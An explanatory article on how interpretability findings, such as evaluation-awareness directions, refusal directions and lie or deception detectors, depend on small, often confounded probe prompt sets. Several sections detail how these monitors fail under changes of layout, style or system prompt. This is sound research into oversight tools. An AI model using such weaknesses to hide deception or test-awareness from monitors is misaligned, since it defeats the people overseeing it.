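# How far interpretability findings depend on a small set of probe prompts

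## What probe prompts are and how findings are drawn from them

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute internally, as distinct from what they output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field back to work on small networks in the 1980s and earlier. Its current motivation is largely safety, because checking only a model's behaviour can miss failures such as deception. Research on large language models, which continue a text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), nearly always starts with probe prompts. These are texts that researchers choose to elicit the internal activity they want to study. Researchers run the model on them, record numbers that it computes on the way to its answer, and draw a conclusion about the model.

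A finding of this kind depends on the prompts as well as the model. The prompt sets can be very small, sometimes under fifty texts, so it matters how much of the finding would hold with a different set.

The word "probe" has two meanings in this literature. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) uses it for the input, where researchers probe a model by giving it well-chosen language and observing its output. Most interpretability papers use it for a probing classifier, a small program that researchers train on the model's internal numbers. A single study normally needs both a probe prompt, which goes into the model, and a probing classifier, which receives only the numbers the model computes from that prompt.

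### Activations, directions, features and circuits

An activation is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a model computes at a given layer and token while processing a text. Layers are the successive stages of the computation, and Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 of them. For the prompt "The capital of France is", each layer produces a vector of thousands of numbers for every token. Researchers usually reduce these to one vector per prompt and layer, either the last token's vector or an average over tokens.

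A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. Finding one usually requires a contrast set, two groups of prompts meant to differ only in that concept. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes an automated agent that builds its own contrast sets. For gender, it writes 25 pairs of sentences, identical within each pair except for the word that carries the gender, and subtracts the average activation of one group from the average of the other. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) explains how a new text is then scored by projecting its activation onto the direction. The further the activation points along the direction, the more strongly the text counts as showing the concept. Researchers can also use steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model is writing, to see whether the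 output shifts.

To build a probing classifier, researchers label each text with some property and train a simple classifier, usually linear, to predict that property from the model's activations. Barez and colleagues mention sentence length as one early target. If the classifier can distinguish long sentences from short ones at layer 10, then layer 10 carries information about length. But the model may not use that information, and the information may owe very little to what the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found responses to social emotion in a dead fish. The paper describes a similar result for a language network with random, untrained weights. A simple classifier on that network's activations predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with nontrivial accuracy.

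A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active units out of thousands. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) mentions one with around 34 million. Each unit is a feature, a candidate for a concept that the model uses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports one in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, that responds both to general discussion of security vulnerabilities and to actual vulnerable code. "Security vulnerability" is then the feature label, a short description of what the feature responds to. Labels usually come from another language model that has looked at some example texts, and they can miss, as the coffins suggest. (Usage is loose here. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, call their directions "feature vectors" although no autoencoder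 is involved.)

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) uses the induction circuit as an example. This circuit combines two kinds of attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. One kind tracks which token came just before, and the other finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. So once a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace, the model is likely to predict "Lovelace" after a second "Ada". Researchers look for circuits by switching off or overwriting components and checking whether the model can still do the task.

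### Four steps from prompts to a claim

The reasoning has much the same shape for all of these:

1. Choose the prompts.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations, or intervene on the activations and record how the output changes.
3. Summarise over the prompts. The summary may be a difference of averages, a classifier's accuracy, the mean effect of removing a component, or a list of the texts on which a feature was most active.
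4. State a claim about the model.

Every number up to step 3 is measured on particular texts. The claim in step 4, such as "the model has a gender direction" or "these heads perform induction", is normally stated without reference to any texts, so read literally it covers inputs that nobody ran. Step 4 is therefore an inference from a sample of prompts to a population of prompts. A polling firm makes a similar inference from a thousand respondents to all the adults in a country, but it defines that population and has a rule for picking respondents. Interpretability researchers rarely define the population of prompts or have a rule for choosing from it.

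Trott raises the problem of samples and populations, but his population consists of models. He asks which other models have a circuit that researchers find in GPT-2, and a footnote mentions prompts as one more axis that would complicate the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* addresses prompts more directly. It treats an explanation as a statistical estimate from sampled inputs and asks researchers to specify the distribution those inputs come from, for example arithmetic prompts or factual questions on a topic. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) is an example of this practice. It describes its findings as "inherently conditioned on the prompt bank" and reports that they hold up only moderately worse on samples from other contexts.

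Intervening on a model gives stronger evidence than only recording from it, but the evidence is still about the same prompts. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can claim that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that the intervention has this effect under the tested conditions. They cannot yet claim that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack.

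Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. One common pattern was stating findings from a single distribution of inputs as if they were general. The figure depends on how they rank verbs such as "encodes". Some researchers may use these verbs out of habit without intending a causal claim, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

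### An example: twenty tests and twenty ordinary requests

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes being tested from being used, which is called evaluation awareness. She writes 20 prompts that announce a test, such as "This is an assessment of your reasoning. Question 4: which of the following is a prime number?", followed by four lettered options. She also writes 20 ordinary requests, such as "can you help me word an email to my landlord about the boiler". She runs the model on all 40 and records the layer 16 activation at the last token of each. She then averages the activations for each kind of prompt and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. Finally, she writes ten new prompts of each kind, projects their activations onto this direction, and finds that it sorts 19 of the 20 correctly. She concludes that the model represents being tested.

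In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction in activation space from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers tested the direction on separate texts from real conversations and benchmarks, and concluded that all six models they studied keep an internal distinction between evaluation and deployment.

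Other differences between the prompts could also explain the 19 out of 20. The test prompts have lettered options and the requests do not, so the direction may represent layout. The test prompts may well be longer, so it may represent length. They also contain words like "assessment" and "question", and a direction for exam vocabulary would sort the fresh prompts just as well. One person wrote all the prompts, so her idea of how a test sounds is in every test prompt, including the ten fresh ones, and another author might have produced a different direction. Studies of other concepts can have the same problem. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as ways in which contrast groups often differ by accident. Using language models to write the prompts does not remove the problem either. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference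 Heterogeneity* (2026), concept directions changed when researchers swapped only the model that wrote the texts.

She could try steering. If she adds the direction and the model starts writing that this looks like an exam, the direction affects the output. But this doesn't show that the direction represents only being tested, because she is adding whatever mixture of testing, layout and vocabulary she extracted.

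She may still be right that the model represents being tested. The other explanations do not rule this out, but she cannot distinguish between the possibilities using her 40 prompts.

### Confounding, variance and narrow coverage

Three different things can be wrong with the inference, and they need different remedies.

Confounding means that the two groups of prompts differ in something besides the concept, and this other property could explain the result. In the example, lettered options always appear with tests, so the researcher attributes the result to "being tested" when "multiple-choice layout" would fit the data equally well.

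Variance means that a different but equally reasonable wording gives a different result. For example, "This is an assessment" and "Your answers will be graded by a human reviewer" both announce a test, and the method gives no reason to prefer either. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) makes this point about the phrase "a prompt that announces an evaluation", which fits many prompts and includes no rule for choosing one. If the direction changes a good deal from one such prompt to another, a paper that reports a result from a single wording does not show how widely the results vary.

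Coverage is narrow when a claim applies to kinds of input that researchers didn't test. All 40 prompts are short, single-turn, and in English, but the claim "the model represents being tested" also covers long conversations, other languages, and agents that work on a task for hours. Similarly, a circuit that researchers found using one sentence template may not explain how the model handles other sentences.

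A finding can be confounded, sensitive to wording, or limited to one kind of prompt, and any of these problems can occur without the others. A researcher could match prompts perfectly in layout, length and vocabulary and still find that a new wording changes the direction. She could also get the same direction from fifty wordings because all fifty include lettered options, which would make the result stable but confounded. A direction could also be unconfounded and stable on short English prompts but useless on anything else.

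Published accounts classify these problems differently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, explanations that fit poorly, incompatible explanations that fit equally well, and mismatches between what researchers measured and what they claim. Variance across wordings falls mostly under estimation error. Confounding and narrow coverage span the other three categories, partly because the paper is about explanations in general, of which prompts are only one part.

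### What a larger set of the same prompts changes

Making a small set larger reduces one of its problems, noise. Scherbakov and colleagues had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty and deception, and then varied how many stories went into each direction. With 8 stories a side, two independently built directions for the same contrast had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). With 128 stories a side, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, and for directions built from two halves of the full set it was above 0.99.

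In the same experiment, the 8-story directions already separated new stories well, with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. (AUROC is the chance that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other; 0.5 is guessing.) Two directions that barely agree can therefore both sort new texts well, so getting 19 out of 20 held-out texts right is weak evidence that the researcher has found the right direction, or even a reproducible one.

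Noise is a separate problem from confounding, as a little algebra shows. Suppose that an activation is a sum of parts, one for the concept, one for layout and so on. Let *a* be the average difference between the groups in the concept and *b* the average difference in layout. Subtracting the group averages gives:

direction = *a* × (concept vector) + *b* × (layout vector) + noise

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states that this works only if the other parts have similar averages in both groups, so that *b* is close to zero. For independent prompts, the noise shrinks with the square root of their number, so going from 20 prompts a side to 2,000 cuts it to a tenth. But if every new test prompt also has lettered options, *b* stays the same, and the researcher gets a very precise estimate of a mixture. This happened in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026), where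 a classifier trained on 1,076 length-matched prompts a side still classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests once they had a benchmark layout.

Similarly, adding questions does not reduce variance across wordings. Asking a hundred more questions under the heading "This is an assessment" averages out differences between questions, but still tests only one heading. For a comparison between four models, Noël reports that unlimited questions with one wording would raise the comparison's reliability (1 is perfect) from 0.018 to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. A study with many outputs may also have few independent prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs as one unit, and notes that treating each row of data as independent would inflate one of its sample sizes more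 than a hundredfold.

Holtzman and Tan give the clearest example of why coverage matters. A model that can add one-digit numbers may be unable to add three-digit ones, and testing it on a thousand more one-digit sums would not show whether it can.

Testing new kinds of prompt can show whether a finding generalises beyond the original kind, which adding more prompts of the same kind cannot. Scherbakov and colleagues used stories in five languages and ten genres, written by two models. They left out one language, genre or generating model at a time and found that the directions still sorted the omitted stories almost perfectly. They note that this shows generalisation only within their own synthetic corpus, so they also searched real chats and web pages. A language model judged the results and confirmed at least one example for every contrast, and at least 16 for nearly all of them. This is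 useful evidence from outside the corpus, but a search among the highest-scoring texts cannot show how many examples of a concept the direction misses.

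## How the form of the prompts enters a measured direction

The difference of means, a term used in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), is one group's average activation minus the other's. The concept enters this calculation only through how the researcher sorts prompts into the two groups, so any consistent difference in layout between the groups also becomes part of the direction. How much this distorts the scores depends on the size of layout's effect relative to the concept's.

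### A worked example with two axes

Suppose that a researcher contrasts test questions that have lettered options with casual requests, and that only two axes of the activations matter. One axis is for whether the prompt is a test and the other, at right angles to it, is for whether it has the layout of a test. Being a test moves the activation by 1 along the concept axis, and test layout moves it by 3 along the format axis. Leaving out the noise:

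activation = *c* × (1, 0) + *f* × (0, 3)

where *c* is 1 for a test and 0 for ordinary use, and *f* is 1 for test layout and 0 for casual wording. Every test prompt in her set has both properties, so that group averages (1, 3). The ordinary requests have neither and average (0, 0). The direction is therefore (1, 3). Its cosine with the concept axis is 1/√(1² + 3²), or 0.32, and its cosine with the format axis is 0.95.

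To score a prompt, she multiplies its activation by the direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the results.

| Kind of prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Test, test layout | (1, 3) | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| Test, casual wording | (1, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Ordinary use, casual wording | (0, 0) | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Ordinary use, test layout | (0, 3) | 0 + 9 = 9 |

The researcher's two groups of prompts score 10 and 0, so she sets the threshold halfway, at 5. This threshold sorts the four kinds of prompt by layout and misclassifies both kinds she left out. She would not notice the error by testing new prompts of the original two kinds, because those also score 10 and 0.

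The layout has such a large effect because it matters twice, once when the researcher builds the direction and again when she scores a prompt with it. If the concept effect is *a* and the format effect is *b*, they contribute *a*² and *b*² to the score, so an effect three times as large contributes nine times as much. An ordinary request in test layout scores *b*², and the threshold is (*a*² + *b*²)/2, so the request is misclassified when *b* is larger than *a*.

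With the same numbers, the AUROC varies greatly with the choice of prompts. It is 1 on the researcher's two original kinds. On all four kinds it is 0.75, because one of the four possible pairings of a test with an ordinary request is in the wrong order, with the casual test (1) scoring below the ordinary request in test layout (9). On that pair alone the AUROC is 0. An AUROC far below 0.5 suggests that the direction follows some property negatively correlated with the concept in those prompts, whereas a direction unrelated to either would score about 0.5.

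Training a probing classifier instead of subtracting averages does not avoid the problem. If the noise is equally large along every axis, the best linear classifier uses exactly the difference of means. If it isn't, the classifier gives more weight to the less noisy axes, which may well include layout. And if the concept and the confound always vary together in the training prompts, no method can separate them using those prompts alone. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes such a case for truth. Classifiers fit in a single context, where the correct answer is also the one the instructions call for, cannot distinguish the two.

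The researcher can remove the effect of layout by adding equal numbers of the two missing kinds of prompt, tests in ordinary layout and ordinary requests in test layout. Half of each group then has test layout, so the tests average (1, 1.5) and the ordinary requests average (0, 1.5). The difference is (1, 0), which is the concept axis.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests the derivation on a real model, using topic instead of layout. The experiment covers ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and compares a balanced set of examples with one in which about 90% come from a single cluster of topics. With the skewed set, a direction computed from simple averages had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its benchmark score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component, which requires knowing each example's topic, raised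 the score to 0.583. The experiment is small, but it supports the account well because removing the topic component alone was enough to restore the score.

### Requests in benchmark layout

Devbunova built all four kinds of prompt for evaluation awareness. The design crosses context (evaluation or deployment, meaning ordinary use) with format (benchmark layout or casual wording):

- Evaluation in benchmark layout: questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic.
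- Deployment in casual wording: the opening messages of real conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users shared.
- Deployment in benchmark layout: ShareGPT messages that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, under instructions not to mention a test.
- Evaluation in casual wording: the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

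The classifier was a logistic regression on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the raw chat messages. To stop the classifier from using length, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat messages for each bin.

The standard classifier learned only from benchmark questions and casual chat messages, as in earlier studies. A second classifier learned from all four kinds of prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each classifier labeled as evaluation at layer 24.

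| Training prompts | Benchmark questions | MuTual first lines | Casual chat messages | Chat messages in benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds (standard) | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds (paired) | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard classifier labels prompts in benchmark layout as evaluation and the rest as not evaluation, as the threshold of 5 does in the worked example. The result hardly depends on the layer, since the classifier mislabels 94.3% to 94.6% of the rewritten chat messages at every layer reported between 8 and 31. Formal language does not explain these errors, because when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote chat messages in an academic tone without the benchmark template, the classifier labeled almost none of them as evaluation. Devbunova also removed answer text that the rewriting had left in some prompts.

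The 94.5% may not all be errors. A model can reasonably infer from a layout such as four lettered options that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a taxonomy of the reasons models give in their written reasoning for suspecting a test, and task formatting is one of them. So Llama may have represented the rewritten messages as tests. The classifier would then be right about the model's internal state and wrong only about where the messages came from. Devbunova concludes that the classifier detects format rather than context, but the figures fit both explanations. Distinguishing them would require prompts whose layout and evident purpose conflict, such as one from a teacher who pastes in her own quiz and asks for help with the typos.

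In either case, accuracy on benchmark questions and chat messages alone cannot settle what the standard classifier detects.

### What paired training establishes

Training on all four kinds cut the errors on rewritten chat messages from 94.5% to 7.2%. This result supports a weaker claim than Devbunova's conclusion that the classifier learned the underlying concept. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) accepts Devbunova's conclusion and describes paired training as recovering "a genuine context signal".

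Devbunova trained the paired classifier on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested it on the other 20%, so every test prompt came from a source the classifier had trained on. Both deployment groups consist of ShareGPT messages, rewritten in one of the groups, and neither evaluation group contains any. Pooling the four groups therefore brings the format gap described in the worked example close to zero, but introduces a source gap, because source is perfectly confounded with context. A classifier that recognised ShareGPT topics, MuTual small talk and DeepSeek-V3's way of writing quiz questions could produce the whole second row of the table without any information about testing.

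The 100% on MuTual makes this more plausible. The first line of an everyday dialogue does not suggest a test, and Devbunova describes this group as a proxy and an approximation. If the paired classifier labels every such line as evaluation, it has probably learned what MuTual lines look like. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the original two groups.

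In the study's one test on new sources, Devbunova ran both classifiers on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for safety testing. Both labeled all 920 as deployment. If "evaluation" means that a prompt comes from a test set, the paired classifier missed every one. But a bluntly worded harmful request could also come from a real user, so "deployment" may be a fair answer. The result is hard to count as a failure, but it is no evidence that the classifier detects evaluation outside its training sources.

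A cleaner test would need at least two sources for each of the four kinds of prompt, so that researchers could train on some and test on the others. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) applies this standard to classifiers for malicious inputs, leaving out one of 13 datasets at a time. It cites earlier work by Fomin in which such classifiers scored 8 to 16 AUROC points lower on omitted datasets than under ordinary cross-validation. The cause of that gap is not settled, since Fomin also found that dataset-specific shortcuts, as read from sparse autoencoder features, did not causally account for it. Still, a gap of that size is a good reason not to rely on an 80/20 split.

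Using the same tasks in both contexts would also help. Devbunova rewrote chat messages as benchmark questions but did not rewrite benchmark questions as chat messages, which would have given a casual evaluation group with a known relation to the original tests. The 16 prompt pairs of Heidari and colleagues come closer. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task in a matching style and length, which keeps layout out of the construction of the direction. Layout still affects the scoring, because the real conversations used to test the direction are laid out differently from the benchmarks, and a direction that still partly encodes format would score higher as a result.

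### Scoring the prompts without the model

Researchers can check for this kind of problem before running the model by training a simple text classifier on the prompts alone. If the classifier separates the two groups well, a high score for the model's activations on the same prompts is weak evidence about the model.

Noël ran this check on 400 prompts that several studies of evaluation awareness have used for scoring. One group consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. The text classifier was a bag-of-words model, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order. It used 725 such counts and no language model. Its AUROC was 0.993 on prompts it had not trained on. The same procedure averaged 0.515 with shuffled labels, so a flaw in the procedure does not explain the result. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595.

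The words that most strongly indicated a test were "choice", "choices" and "would", which reflect multiple-choice questions. Those that most strongly indicated a user were "write", "message" and "me", which reflect people asking for things. The same problem appears in prompts used to study refusal. On a standard set of harmful and harmless instructions that researchers use to find a refusal direction, the bag-of-words score was also 0.993, and length alone reached 0.799.

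The check shows that a perfect score on these 400 prompts is possible without any representation of being tested. This is a finding about the prompts, and it does not show that any published direction relies on their wording. Noël also warns against concluding that the text classifier beat the directions, since it learned from labelled prompts in the scoring set and they did not. A fairer comparison for a direction is a content-free control, constructed the same way but with the meaning removed.

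A low bag-of-words score would be only partly reassuring, because word counts miss layout, word order and other features that a language model could pick up. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) compared classifiers for deception with a text-only baseline on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. For the two largest models, the baseline scored below 0.5, so the data passed this check. But the activation classifiers for those models did badly when the style of the answers changed.

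### Harmful requests, lies and deception

Classifiers for other concepts have failed in much the same way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. The harmful requests came from sets such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from general instruction sets. Accuracy on held-out prompts was above 98%, but a bag-of-words baseline came close here too, mostly scoring above 95%.

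They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request and keep its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench, accuracy was 99.5% on the original prompts and 20.6% on the harmless versions, so the classifier marked nearly four in five harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless requests into a different sentence form, accuracy rose to 96.0%. In the worked example, the harmless versions correspond to ordinary requests in test layout, which score 9. Paraphrasing them removes the format part, and the score drops to 0. The substitutions also produce some odd English, which the paraphrases probably smooth out, so sentence form may not be the only thing that changed. Single words also affected the classifiers, which raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary,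 such as "How to kill a Python process".

Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether requests were harmful, and Llama-3.1 was right on 99.8% of AdvBench. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the classifiers do not use this knowledge. This may be true, but they report direct answers only for the original datasets, where a model that relied on the same wording would also have done well. Asking about the harmless rewrites would have been the better test.

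In lie detection, the confound is often the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most published lie detectors did reasonably well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But a role prompt preceded every false answer and no true one, so a detector could get a perfect score from the system prompt alone.

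The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answer after the same role prompt. One detector's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438. Both detectors came from training data in which instructions to be honest or dishonest matched the label. Two detectors from training data without that pattern barely changed (0.899 to 0.885, and 0.906 to 0.901). The training data did not fully predict the size of the drop, since another detector built from contrasting honesty instructions fell only from 0.921 to 0.824. Scores below 0.5 indicate an inverted ranking. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest this happens because a true answer given in the role of a flat-earther disobeys the system prompt, so a detector that tracks obedience ranks it below the lie.

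A separate test of obedience used questions such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer was given in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and an incorrect answer in the right ones, "[11]". All but one of the earlier detectors scored below 0.4, so they responded more to the brackets than to whether the sum was correct. The exception was a detector that had ranked answers the wrong way round elsewhere.

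The repair by von Klinski and colleagues resembles Devbunova's paired training. They added examples in which the system prompt demands wrong answers, so that a truthful answer is a disobedient one. The resulting detector scored 0.976 when both answers came after the role prompt. Unlike Devbunova, they tested the repair on role-play material that was not in the training data, so their result is stronger evidence. But this approach removes only the confounds that researchers have thought of. On Gemma 4, one earlier detector passed the obedience test and two similar tests almost perfectly, yet scored 0.171 when both answers came after the role prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues do not know what other confound caused the low score.

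Kumar's study shows how hard it can be to judge the size of such a failure. The training data consisted of factual questions with an instruction to answer either honestly or falsely. The classifier for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.993 on this kind of data, but its average fell to 0.485 when a further instruction asked for the answers in one of eight styles, such as pirate or formal academic. In a second experiment, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and also moved to a different layer. The score on the other four styles was then 0.983, but the original classifier already scored 0.921 on them at that layer. Most of the apparent collapse therefore came with the choice of layer, and the gain from more varied training was about 0.06.

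It is also unclear what the improved classifier detects. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly, yet the original classifier scored these as highly as the successful lies. Kumar concludes that the original classifier probably detects the instruction to deceive, and that the improved version, with its varied styles, may do so too. Joshi and colleagues found a related weakness in published deception classifiers, which often raised false alarms when a model was openly sarcastic, translated a deceptive sentence or recited one as an actor in rehearsal.

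### When format changes the concept part

The worked example assumes that the effects of concept and format add up, so that being a test moves the activation by the same amount in every layout. Some results suggest this is too simple.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well classifiers separate true from false statements after changes that keep the content, including typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish. The other studies applied an existing classifier to new text, but this one trained a new classifier on each altered version, so a format gap between training and test prompts cannot explain a drop in the score. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original simple statements and fell steadily as the text became less probable under the model. The same happened with other datasets and model families. In terms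 of the example, the concept effect *a* itself shrinks as the wording becomes less familiar. This dependence on wording is a property of the model, so a better contrast set would measure it more accurately but not remove it.

The additive account also implies that text shared by both groups cancels out in the subtraction. David and Fomin tested something close to this by appending the same sentence to every harmful and harmless prompt and reading the activation at its end. On Llama-3.1-8B, a sentence asking the model to label the input as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC on omitted datasets by 3.8 points. A version with the meaningless labels A and B raised it by 3.6 points, and an irrelevant sentence about the ocean made almost no difference. The request to classify seems to have changed how the model processed the preceding text. Using the same frame for both groups keeps the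 frame from being a confound, but the measured direction can still depend on which frame the researcher chose.

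## Prompt sets written by language models

Repairing a contrast set usually means writing the kinds of prompt it lacks, and the number of kinds grows quickly. Two contexts, two layouts and a dozen topics make 48 combinations, each of which needs several examples. Few researchers will write all of these by hand. A language model can write them quickly and cheaply, and the researcher can specify each prompt's topic, length and layout, which is hard to do with texts from the web.

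### From an instruction to a direction

Researchers usually start with an instruction that describes the concept and the constraints on the texts. One model writes texts for each side of the contrast, and a second model (or the same one) discards those that miss the concept. The researchers then run the remaining texts through the model under study and compute the direction from its activations. *PERSONA* (2026) automates nearly all of this for personality traits. Given a description of a trait, a model writes the opposing system prompts, the questions meant to bring out the trait, and the rubric for scoring the answers.

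Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a much larger set of texts than most handcrafted studies could. To build directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, they had the same model write 12 one-paragraph stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in total. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.

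The stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the subtraction cancels the topics and Sonnet's general way of writing fiction, but not writing habits that appear only in the stories for some emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that properties unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores. To correct for this, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the axes that accounted for half of the variance in those activations, and removed those axes from the directions. Their main findings also held without this step.

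To check the stories, they read ten random ones for each of 30 emotions, or about one story in 680. Paying people to read all 205,200 stories once would have cost about $128,000 at the lower rate in Karne (2026), *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Karne paid native speakers $125 to $200 to judge 200 pairs of sentences.

The sample stories that Sofroniew and colleagues print show which habits might survive the subtraction. Six of the 30 stories for *desperate*, *nervous*, *surprised*, *calm*, *angry* and *loving* have a character called Marcus, but he appears under five of the six emotions, so the subtraction should mostly remove him. Details that recur within a single emotion are more of a problem. Four of the five surprised characters have a slack jaw or an open mouth, two of the five nervous ones wipe their palms on their jeans, and four of the five calm stories describe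 something as steady or even. The instructions may be partly responsible. For a related set of dialogues, the researchers told the model to make each emotion evident without using its name or a synonym, and the stories read as if they follow a similar rule. Without the word "nervous", the model has to show nervousness some other way, and it often uses the same sign.

A direction for nervousness could therefore be partly a direction for fidgeting. Sofroniew and colleagues have some good evidence that fidgeting is not the main part. When they scored web documents and chat logs, the highest-scoring passages illustrated the right emotions. The directions also matched 12 user messages that describe a situation without naming the emotion, such as an eviction notice after 18 months without work. In templates such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", the scores changed when only the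 dose changed. The sample of messages and templates is small, but they have neither the style nor the gestures of the stories. The researchers still think some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

Because Sonnet is both writer and subject, the stories contain what it associates with each emotion, which helps in finding its own concept of that emotion. Sonnet also assigns them high probability. Haller and colleagues found that true and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less familiar to the model, so stories in the model's own words are probably a favourable case. Directions from them could look cleaner than directions from text by people who write differently.

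### How repetitive model-written text is

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that "once upon a time" appears in 59.38% of the stories in TinyStories, a collection of model-written children's stories. In the newer SimpleStories collection, the most common four-word phrase is "took a deep breath", at 7.49%. Grammatical variety improved much less, as 88.9% of the stories in SimpleStories still contain at least one of the collection's hundred most common grammatical patterns, compared with 100% in TinyStories.

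Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, call these patterns syntactic templates. Their program replaces every word with its part of speech and looks for recurring sequences. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only one word but fit the same template. For film reviews, an average of 95% of the models' summaries contained a common six-word template, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. Changing the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses each word, made almost no difference. For one model, the figure stayed between 95.8% and 97.8% under every setting.

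These percentages exaggerate the difference, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. The comparison below of human-written and GPT-4o summaries therefore includes the number of templates per word as well as the share of texts that contain a template.

| Summaries of | People: texts with a template | People: templates per word | GPT-4o: texts with a template | GPT-4o: templates per word |
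|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46.4% | 0.040 | 98.2% | 0.041 |
| News articles | 36.0% | 0.013 | 91.0% | 0.026 |
| Medical studies | 83.3% | 0.049 | 95.7% | 0.011 |

GPT-4o is twice as repetitive as people on news, about equally repetitive on films, and much less repetitive on medical studies, where human authors follow a fixed format. Some other models are clearly more repetitive than people on films, with Llama-3-70B at 0.151 templates per word. These models are old, and the figures may not hold for current ones. The results still suggest that repetition depends on the kind of text as well as on who writes it.

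Repetition of ideas matters more for probe prompts and is harder to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. It used an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar vectors, and measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine between their vectors. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same motto when asked to write one for a social media page.

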